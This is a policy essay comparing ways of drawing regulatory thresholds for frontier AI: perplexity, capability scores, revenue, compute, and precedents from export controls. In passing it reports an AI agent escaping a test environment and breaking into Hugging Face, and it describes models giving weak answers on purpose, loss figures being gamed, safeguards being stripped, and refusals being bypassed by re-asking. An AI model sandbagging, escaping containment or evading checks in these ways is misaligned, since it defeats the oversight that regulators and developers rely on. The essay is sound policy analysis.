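Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens in a text. Its losses are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so its perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. This average uncertainty is the same as that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

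Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70.

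Perplexity accounts for efficiency gains in pretraining that a compute threshold misses. If a company learns to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the compute, its compute total falls but its perplexity stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says that perplexity has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A company can measure perplexity during pretraining, before it has a finished model to test.

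It can also show a change of pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured all the models on the same set of text from its own codebase, which makes them easier to compare. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the set is small. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the shape of the trend, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

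### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before exceeding each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. The education researcher Stephen Downes, in a 2026 piece with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

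Downes has a point about the wording, because an evolving limit restrains nobody until the parties agree on a number and on what would justify raising it. Pachocki had been a little more specific. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

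Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important problem with using loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrates this with OpenAI's models, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's measure of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

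OpenAI's longer record supports the objection. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. A limit set slightly above GPT-4's level might have permitted most of that progress.

Kaplan also says that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a company trains a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model's loss on any token containing that letter is infinite, and so is its perplexity on any text that includes such a token.

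The company could use a subtler trick, such as teaching the model to give a probability of one in a billion to some symbol that makes up 1% of the test text. Each occurrence would add about 20.7 to the total loss, raising the average by about 0.2. On OpenAI's scale, that would make a model at 0.76 look almost as weak as GPT-3.5.

Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to recover hidden abilities. But some cases would be harder, such as a company with a good technical reason to train its model to predict several tokens at once, which might worsen the model's next-token loss.

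Even honest companies may produce loss figures that outsiders can't compare, because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80, but one company splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4 and OpenAI's mathematics model. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this. Larsen and colleagues expect that a third party could easily make a shared test text. OpenAI's private code would be a poor choice, since its rivals can't use it and it may be a weak measure of a model's knowledge of biology.

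Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. According to Lorica, Kaplan also warns that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues point out that the companies could then advance very quickly once somebody raised the limit.

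Larsen and colleagues accept most of this and still support a limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think it would slow development and that companies could later extend the standard to cover what it misses. Their argument is reasonable for a rule meant to slow progress in general, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know which models can break into networks. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Without such predictions, officials can't choose a loss that marks when a particular danger appears.

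Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The second and third are closer to dangerous capabilities, but measuring them raises the same testing difficulties that a stand-in was supposed to avoid.

### General capability scores

An overall capability score combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes a well-known index of these scores. Its researchers can compare the scores with the compute used to train each model to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. A regulator could use that estimate to decide when a compute threshold has become too high.

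A general score used as the threshold includes the gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity leaves out. Like METR's time horizons, general scores are better for ranking models than for measuring how much more dangerous one is than another.

Cedar would get a low general score despite being the best model at virology, while a model that excelled at mathematics but was very bad at hacking would get a high one. A company can also keep the score down by making its model give weak answers on purpose. A general score also lacks one of the main advantages of counting compute, because no one can test the model until the company finishes training it.

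### State laws that count revenue

American state laws combine a compute threshold with company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer must also, together with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

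New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Later amendments replaced this threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

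Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and applies to large frontier developers. From 2028 it will require them to undergo annual independent audits, which no earlier state law did.

Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. Few would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework, and counting affiliates together prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting up. But revenue mainly shows which companies can afford the duties. Alder's company, which has 150 employees and trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would probably be below both Californian thresholds.

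The revenue test also excludes a laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors but has nothing to sell yet, even if its model is the best in the world. The test also applies with a delay, since a company that first earns more than $500 million in 2027 doesn't become a large developer under SB 53 until January 2028. A test based on spending would cover the investor-funded laboratory sooner, though the laboratory might dispute which costs belong to training.

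### Whether to regulate companies instead of models

These laws still depend on a model, because a company's revenue matters only if it trains one using more than 10²⁶ operations. A legislator could go further and put the duties on any company that spends enough on AI, covering everything it develops.

Brundage and colleagues give a reason for doing so in their case for outside audits. They argue that risk depends on how a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance interact, so even rigorous tests of one model are not enough. A company with a harmless product might have a much more capable model in its laboratory, with poorly protected weights. Harm can also arise before a developer releases anything. For example, the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment.

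A company-wide rule would cover a small model that a leading laboratory had distilled from a larger one, as well as Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Officials wouldn't have to decide again whether the rule applied each time the company released an update. Some duties, such as protecting computers against theft and giving safety staff enough authority, make sense only for a whole organisation.

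However, a model can remain dangerous after it leaves its developer's control. If Alder's developer posts the weights online and then goes bankrupt, people can still use Alder to hack into hospitals, and no company remains to carry out the duties. A rule for big companies also misses small ones with dangerous models. It doesn't identify which of a big company's 40 models needs the strongest safeguards either, so the company would still have to test them.

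Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition could include a small company with an excellent model, but it is harder to use than a revenue figure because auditors would have to measure how far each company was behind the best.

### The stand-ins side by side

Nobody has measured the error rates of these thresholds, so the table gives rough judgements of how each measure would perform if a rule used it alone.

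| Stand-in | How early a company knows it | How hard it is to game | Whom it misses | Whom it covers needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the budget | Fairly hard if inspectors can see chip records, but distillation is a way around it | Efficient, distilled and specialised models | Large, weak models |
| Perplexity | During pretraining, with forecasts beforehand | Easy without auditors | Models that improve mostly through reinforcement learning | Good predictors that are poor at dangerous tasks |
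| General capability score | After training | Fairly easy, by giving weak answers | Specialists such as Cedar | Strong all-rounders without a dangerous skill |
| Company revenue | At the end of the year | Hard if auditors check the accounts | Small companies and laboratories with nothing to sell | Big companies with harmless models |
| Spending on training | Before training, from the budget | Depends on the accounting rules | Cheap but capable models | Expensive failures |

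A rule that combines two of these measures can miss far more dangerous models if a developer must exceed both thresholds than if exceeding either one is enough. Suppose a compute threshold misses 20% of dangerous models and a revenue threshold misses 30%, independently of each other. A rule that requires both, like California's test for large developers, would miss 44%, while one that requires either would miss only 6% but cover many more harmless models.

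The errors aren't independent, because small companies tend to use less compute. The rule requiring both thresholds would therefore miss somewhat less than 44%, and the rule requiring either would miss more than 6%. Requiring both is easier to defend when the duty is an expensive audit. If developers only have to run a few basic capability tests, covering any developer above either threshold seems better, because an unnecessary test costs little.

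Neither combination would cover Cedar, because its developer is a small company that used little compute. To cover it, legislators would have to name virology as a skill of concern and require every developer that trains on virology data, whatever its size, to test for that skill. Question sets are probably the only tests cheap enough to require of all those developers.

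## How the line moves after it is drawn

A capability test covers one version of a model, with certain tools, on a certain day. Afterwards, people may alter the model or find better ways to use it. Rival developers may also overtake it, and its once rare abilities may become common. Any of these changes can make a designation out of date, even if the original test was sound.

### Changes to a model after its test

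Further training can add abilities that a model lacked at release. OpenAI studied this before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that training the model for harmful purposes improved its performance, especially in biology, but left it on average below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions were below the High threshold for biology and hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The decision not to designate the model therefore held for a well-equipped attacker using the methods of that summer, but it might not hold for one using the methods of 2027.

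Better tools can raise a model's performance without any change to its weights. Gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9% without tools and 19.0% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On a set of difficult science questions, tools added less than one point.

Some of the gain can come from the software around the model. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) put small models inside scaffolds, which here are simple programs that call the model many times and keep track of earlier results. These combinations did significantly better than models trained to imitate them. The paper also proves, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computation, that such a program can compute things that a model of fixed depth cannot compute in a single pass. A regulator who orders a new test only when somebody retrains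 the weights would miss such gains, so a finding that a model is below a threshold may no longer hold once someone builds it a better scaffold.

A model can also do more if its user pays for more computing time per task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect on hacking by changing how many tokens a model could use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of finishing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the task length rose to about 14 hours. A law with an 8-hour threshold would therefore exempt these models if they were tested with the smaller token limit and designate them if they were tested with the larger one. Lyptus Research found a similar gain for GPT-5.3 Codex. Its time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had 10 million tokens instead of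 2 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an attack to see if it succeeds. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. But in hacking, officials can't safely dismiss large computing budgets as unrealistic, because prices vary widely between models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open-weight model.

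People who hold the weights can also remove safeguards with a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of compute, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Some safeguards can be bypassed without removing them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. If a model's safeguards were removed, a designation that disregards safeguards, as the 2023 American definition did, would still apply, but a decision to allow the model's release because its safeguards worked would no longer be justified.

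These changes mostly increase what someone can get out of a model, so a designation based on a demonstrated ability usually still holds months later. An exemption is less likely to hold. *MAIAM* points out that one released model can lead to many modified versions that would have failed the original test, and that nobody has to test them before use.

### Two years of talks

Even if nobody touches a designated model, newer ones will overtake it. If the length of the tasks AI models can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it would grow by a factor of

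2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 in one year, and 2^(24/3.6) ≈ 102 in two.

Suppose governments open talks on models that can do hacking tasks that would take a person 24 hours, at a time when only the best models can do them. If the talks take two years, the best models could by then do tasks of about 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A threshold meant for two or three leading models might cover almost every new general-purpose model by the time the governments sign.

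Negotiators could address this by writing the expected growth into the agreement, so that the threshold rises automatically, but estimates of the growth rate also change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could do was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI later cut that figure to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first estimate implies growth of 8 times and the second about 34 times. If the governments had used the first estimate and METR's rate had turned out to be right, their threshold would have ended up too low by a factor of almost 13.

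Two models released in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend. The estimate also depends on how many tokens models can use in testing. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

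Parts of a definition that seem purely technical, such as the minimum size in Biden's 2023 order, can become outdated just as quickly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 met that minimum. Llama 3 8B, a newer model with about 8 billion parameters, did not, yet NTIA's *Recommendations* reported in July 2024 that it outperformed Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks.

### What people could already do without the model

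A model adds less danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Policymakers call the extra danger its marginal risk. Anthropic relied on this idea when it argued that weaker models could reproduce the results reported from Fable 5.

Whether a model would significantly advance dangerous capabilities can change while testers are still assessing it. OpenAI assessed whether gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, at first comparing it mainly with a version of DeepSeek R1. During the assessment, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI found that on most of its tests some other open-weight model now scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level, and concluded that its own release was unlikely to make a significant difference.

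Comparing each new model with those already available is a sensible way to judge one release, but it can hide the cumulative increase in risk. Suppose 5% of novices could complete some dangerous task without AI, and each of ten successive models adds 2 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model made little difference, yet the share of novices who succeed has risen from 5% to 25%. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's policy, captures the whole increase, but it also attributes to the tenth model what the other nine had already made possible.

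The total is hard to reduce because nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers. But people who have already downloaded the file can keep it on private computers and pass it on. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. If OpenAI found a serious danger in it, the company could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone switch.

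### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each leading open-weight model by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177. The true lag may be longer, since developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI, using its own general index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

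Estimates of the lag are mostly a little longer for hacking than for overall ability. In July, AISI put the hacking lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that estimate for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Which lag is longer depends on the tests, though. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model about six months older in overall ability and one four months older in hacking.

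The attack on the simulated company network has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026) and AISI reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. The network has no active defenders, so the result applies only to small, weakly protected systems. Still, a threshold set at completing the attack at least once in ten attempts would by then have covered a model that anyone could download.

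NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when a closed model first shows an ability and when an open-weight model matches it. Restrictions on weights work best within that period, because an open-weight model with the ability may be impossible to remove from circulation. By current estimates, the period lasts roughly three to seven months. If the parties to an agreement met once a year, an ability could spread from one company's closed model to a freely downloadable one between meetings.

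*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of Concordia AI and Z.AI, proposes lower triggers for open-weight models than for closed ones. This is because a closed developer that sets its threshold slightly too high can add filters or withdraw the model, while an open-weight developer has to allow in advance for whatever other people might later add. The proposal is notable because Z.AI itself publishes some of the most capable open weights.

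How much harm the spread of these abilities causes is still uncertain. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April, cyberattacks would have increased but the world would have been more or less fine. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of hacking ability, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. A wave of critical software flaws then came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it.

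Lambert has a good point that finding a flaw is well short of carrying out an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An attacker would still have to lure people to a harmful website. Defenders use these models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agent broke in. But a month is too short to show much, since criminals may take longer to prepare an attack and victims don't always make attacks public. Lambert's evidence also concerns hacking, where defenders can repair flaws, so it has little bearing on biological weapons.

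### Absolute and relative thresholds

Whether a designated model stays designated as newer models improve depends on whether the threshold is absolute or relative. The table shows six invented models over three years, including Alder, which broke into 31 of 50 practice networks. The absolute rule covers any model that breaks into at least 25 networks. The relative rule covers any model that does at least as well as the best model of a year earlier, so its threshold rises from 20 to 31 and then to 40.

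| Model and year of release | Networks, out of 50 | Absolute rule | Relative rule, year 1 | Relative rule, year 2 | Relative rule, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, year 1 | 31 | Covered from year 1 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Hazel, year 1 | 22 | Never covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Rowan, year 2 | 40 | Covered from year 2 | | Covered | Covered |
| Maple, year 2 | 28 | Covered from year 2 | | Not covered | Not covered |
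| Larch, year 3 | 48 | Covered from year 3 | | | Covered |
| Willow, year 3 | 36 | Covered from year 3 | | | Not covered |

The absolute rule covers one model in the first year, three in the second and five in the third. With realistic numbers of models, a small office might soon have more than it could supervise. The relative rule always covers two, but in the third year it stops covering Alder, which can still break into 31 networks. Alder's developer could then post the weights online without any of the duties that had applied the year before. The relative rule never covers Willow, even though Willow is better at break-ins than Alder was when officials designated Alder.

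Two published definitions use a one-year window of this kind. The definition of frontier AI that Brundage and colleagues use for audits measures the year's lag on general benchmarks. The definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, covers a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum also allows comparisons on tests of high-risk abilities, so a model that excels at something dangerous could qualify despite mediocre general scores.

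Brundage and colleagues admit that time windows have problems. If progress slowed, the best model from a year ago would be close to today's best, and very few models would fall between them. A sudden acceleration would have the opposite effect. The number of models under supervision would therefore depend on how fast the industry progressed, regardless of how the danger had changed.

A reasonable defence of a relative rule is that, by year 3, Alder adds little to what attackers can do with Rowan or Larch, and defenders have had two years to prepare. But this assumes that defenders used the time, and a hospital that hasn't updated its software is as vulnerable to Alder as it was in year 1.

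A relative rule seems better for deciding which models to examine first, because nobody yet understands the newest and most capable ones. It also exempts most of the industry, which is why Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models near the frontier. An absolute rule is better for duties meant to prevent a particular harm, such as guarding weights against theft, but the parties then need a way to keep it up to date.

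### Repairs and what they cost in predictability

The simplest fix is to review the threshold on fixed dates. Companies can plan around an annual review, but at METR's rate the best models would improve tenfold between reviews. Reviewing every three months would reduce that to a factor of about 1.8, but a company that started a long training run in spring would not know which threshold would apply when it finished in autumn.

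Models can be retested when something changes instead of on a set date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an assumption fails. Major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, would also trigger a review. A developer could therefore lose permission to sell a model because of something it didn't foresee. A developer that updates its product every week would also need to know which updates trigger a review. The hardest triggers are those outside the developer's control, such as a better scaffold built by someone else or a fall in the price of computing.

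Better reporting would make some of these surprises rarer. AISI recommends publishing a curve of a model's results against its token budget instead of a single score. If the curve is flat when the test ends, a larger budget probably won't change the result. If it is still rising, the score is a minimum and the model may need a retest soon.

Legislators can also let a technical body update the test, as the EU's AI Act does by allowing the Commission to amend thresholds and add benchmarks. Such a body can replace leaked tasks much faster than a parliament can amend a law, but the people bound by its decisions lose some influence over them. A change that looks technical can have a drastic effect. For example, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million would make the best models look seven times as capable. One compromise is to let the body choose the tasks, tools and budgets, require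 it to give some months' notice before changing the passing score, and let legislators decide which kinds of danger are covered and what duties apply.

NTIA's 2024 monitoring proposal would keep policy more predictable, because the government would attach a set of possible responses to each threshold in advance. Companies couldn't know when a threshold would be crossed, but they would have a good idea of what might follow.

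Finally, an absolute rule needs a way to remove designations, or its list will only grow. A model may deserve removal because the danger has fallen, for example after software makers have repaired the flaws it can exploit. The case is weaker if other models have merely caught up. Once equivalent weights are free to download, expensive protection against theft achieves little, but the developer can still usefully watch for misuse by its own customers. If availability elsewhere were always enough for removal, a company could free its model from every duty by publishing the weights of an equally capable one.

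A mistaken removal also harms the government more than the company. Officials can reimpose a reporting duty, but they can't secure weights that the developer has published in the meantime, so they should demand much stronger evidence before lifting a security duty. Developers would then find it harder to predict when that duty will end.

### What can stay fixed

Drafters can keep the description of the danger fixed for a long time. "Enables a novice to break into hospital networks" will mean much the same in ten years, though the tasks that test for it will change. Drafters can also fix who decides, how a company can object and what records it must keep. A record of what a particular set of weights did with stated tools and a stated budget stays true, and anyone who holds the weights can repeat the test.

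The tasks, tools, token budget, passing score and any figure for training compute will all need replacing. The list of designated models will change most often. A finding that a model lacks an ability should have an expiry date, after which the developer of a closed model must test again. For an open-weight model, the finding that matters is the one made before release, and it must allow for what other people will add.

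## How earlier arms and export controls drew performance lines

Export officials have spent decades updating the performance thresholds in their control lists. Some thresholds have not changed since the Cold War, while others have needed revision every year or two.

### Computers

The United States restricts exports of fast computers because they can help a country design nuclear weapons and manage a battlefield. In the 1990s the Commerce Department measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which a manufacturer could calculate from a computer's design. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a study for Congress, traces the limits up to 2002. Later limits are in weighted teraflops (WT). The table shows the main steps. "Tier 3" was a group of about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

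| Date | Licence needed above | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | All exports |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | New definition of a high-performance computer |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilians | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | International list |
| September 2016 | 12.5 WT, up from 8.0 | International list |
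| March 2023 | 70 WT, up from 29 | International list |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in the ten years to 2002, about doubling every year. Officials had to keep raising it because ordinary products kept overtaking it. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit. At the rate METR estimates, the tasks that AI models can finish would lengthen almost a thousandfold in three years.

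Some buyers evaded the rules. Russia's nuclear weapons centre at Arzamas-16 obtained 16 IBM computers after the United States had refused to license such sales. Buyers could also get around the limit legally by linking many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. When the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. One of the clusters GAO pictured was at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Clusters were an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer, because they were harder to operate than to build, as experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO.

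MTOPS had also begun to rank computers badly. The formula counted short, simple operations that cheap chips performed for sound and video, which overstated the scientific power of ordinary machines by as much as a factor of two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with a measure based on the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use. In simplified form,

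APP = w × R,

where APP is "adjusted peak performance" in weighted teraflops, R is the peak rate in trillions of high-precision operations per second, and w is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Vector processors apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and officials considered them more important for national security. A vector computer with a peak rate of 2 trillion operations per second scored 1.8 WT and needed a licence. A machine with the same peak rate and ordinary processors scored 0.6 WT, below the limit of 0.75.

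Anyone with a chip's datasheet can repeat this calculation, so a foreign government can check the Commerce Department's arithmetic itself. Intel calculates its processors' scores from its own datasheets, and AMD (2026) publishes scores for its server chips.

The limits now come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has revised its common export lists every year since 1996. Members agree on changes by consensus and then amend their own rules, so they don't need a new treaty. Each member decides whether to grant a licence and can approve a sale that another has refused.

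Even this procedure can be slow. The members agreed in December 2021 to raise the limit from 29 to 70 WT, but the United States did not apply the change until March 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The members expected the new limit, 2.4 times the old one, to leave room for a few years' growth. At METR's rate, the length of the tasks AI models can finish would grow about 18-fold in the 15 months between the agreement and the US change.

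GAO's more serious criticism was that officials raised the limit to match what was already on sale, without working out what a foreign military could do with the faster machines. Speed was a weak guide to danger in any case. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS computer, and physicists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure everyone could apply was better than none. It did make licensing predictable, but that doesn't show that the limit kept anything important from a rival.

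### Missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement with 35 members, has used the same range and payload threshold since its early years. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting any rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km. The payload threshold is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Members have more discretion over missiles that have the range but carry less, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020).

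Range and payload are physical quantities that engineers can calculate from a missile's design or measure in a flight test. But a missile's range depends on its load. China's M-11 could carry about 800 kg for about 280 km, which seemed to put it just below the 300 km line. American officials objected that it could fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg load. In 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by their inherent capability, which meant counting what the M-11 could do with the lighter load. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) likewise requires governments to consider this trade-off when they review an export.

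A missile's range can depend as much on its flight path as on its payload. When France and Britain wanted to sell the Black Shaheen cruise missile to the United Arab Emirates, the United States objected that it exceeded the performance limit. According to the analyst Dennis Gormley, cited by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), the sellers had calculated the missile's range at sea level, although it could fly farther at high altitude, where flight is more efficient.

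The annex now leaves less room for such arguments. Governments must assume a full fuel tank, no wind and the trajectory that gives a rocket its greatest range. For drones and cruise missiles, they must assume a one-way trip on the most fuel-efficient flight profile. They must also ignore limits the operator could lift, such as the reach of a data link. In AI terms, the MTCR has specified the elicitation, because everyone must judge a missile by the most it could do under conditions stated in advance.

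The numbers have lasted partly because the physics of missiles changes slowly. The 2024 edition of the annex changed only one entry, on a type of steel. States outside the regime can also use the numbers. In 2000 China, which wasn't a member, promised not to help other countries develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles and defined them by the same range and payload, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*.

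The line has caused more trouble with drones. It covered large surveillance drones that had little to do with nuclear attack, and in 2018 the United States proposed treating some of them more leniently based on their maximum speed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. The proposal failed to win consensus. In July 2020 the United States dropped the presumption of denial for drones slower than 800 km/h on its own, although close allies had asked it not to, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*.

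The United States loosened its interpretation of the MTCR further in 2025. An official told Reuters the aim was to become "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. The United States had a fair technical argument that the line was out of date for drones, but its commercial interest was equally clear. The text itself did not change, because a single member's objection can block an amendment.

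### AI chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips for training advanced AI. A chip needed a licence if it reached thresholds for both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its restricted chips with slower connections. It cut the A800's connection speed from the threshold of 600 gigabytes per second to 400. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* points out that the rule had not limited the computing performance of the processors sold to China.

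A year later officials dropped the connection test and added "performance density", a chip's performance score divided by its area in square millimetres. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a chip for data centres now needed a regular licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. A 500-square-millimetre chip that scores 3,000 has a density of 6, so it needs the licence. Spreading the same performance over 750 square millimetres lowers the density to 4, so a lighter procedure applies, but the chip costs more to make.

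Officials had also learned from the problem with clusters, so they applied the thresholds to the whole circuit board. A company can't avoid the rule by splitting a powerful processor into several small ones on one board. The rule still depends on purpose in one respect, since a chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres gets lighter treatment.

Chip designers can easily calculate the scores, but outsiders may have less information. CSET notes that factories that make chips for other companies can't screen design files for performance and density, so they mostly rely on what their customers tell them. Officials gave the factories a cruder warning sign: a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

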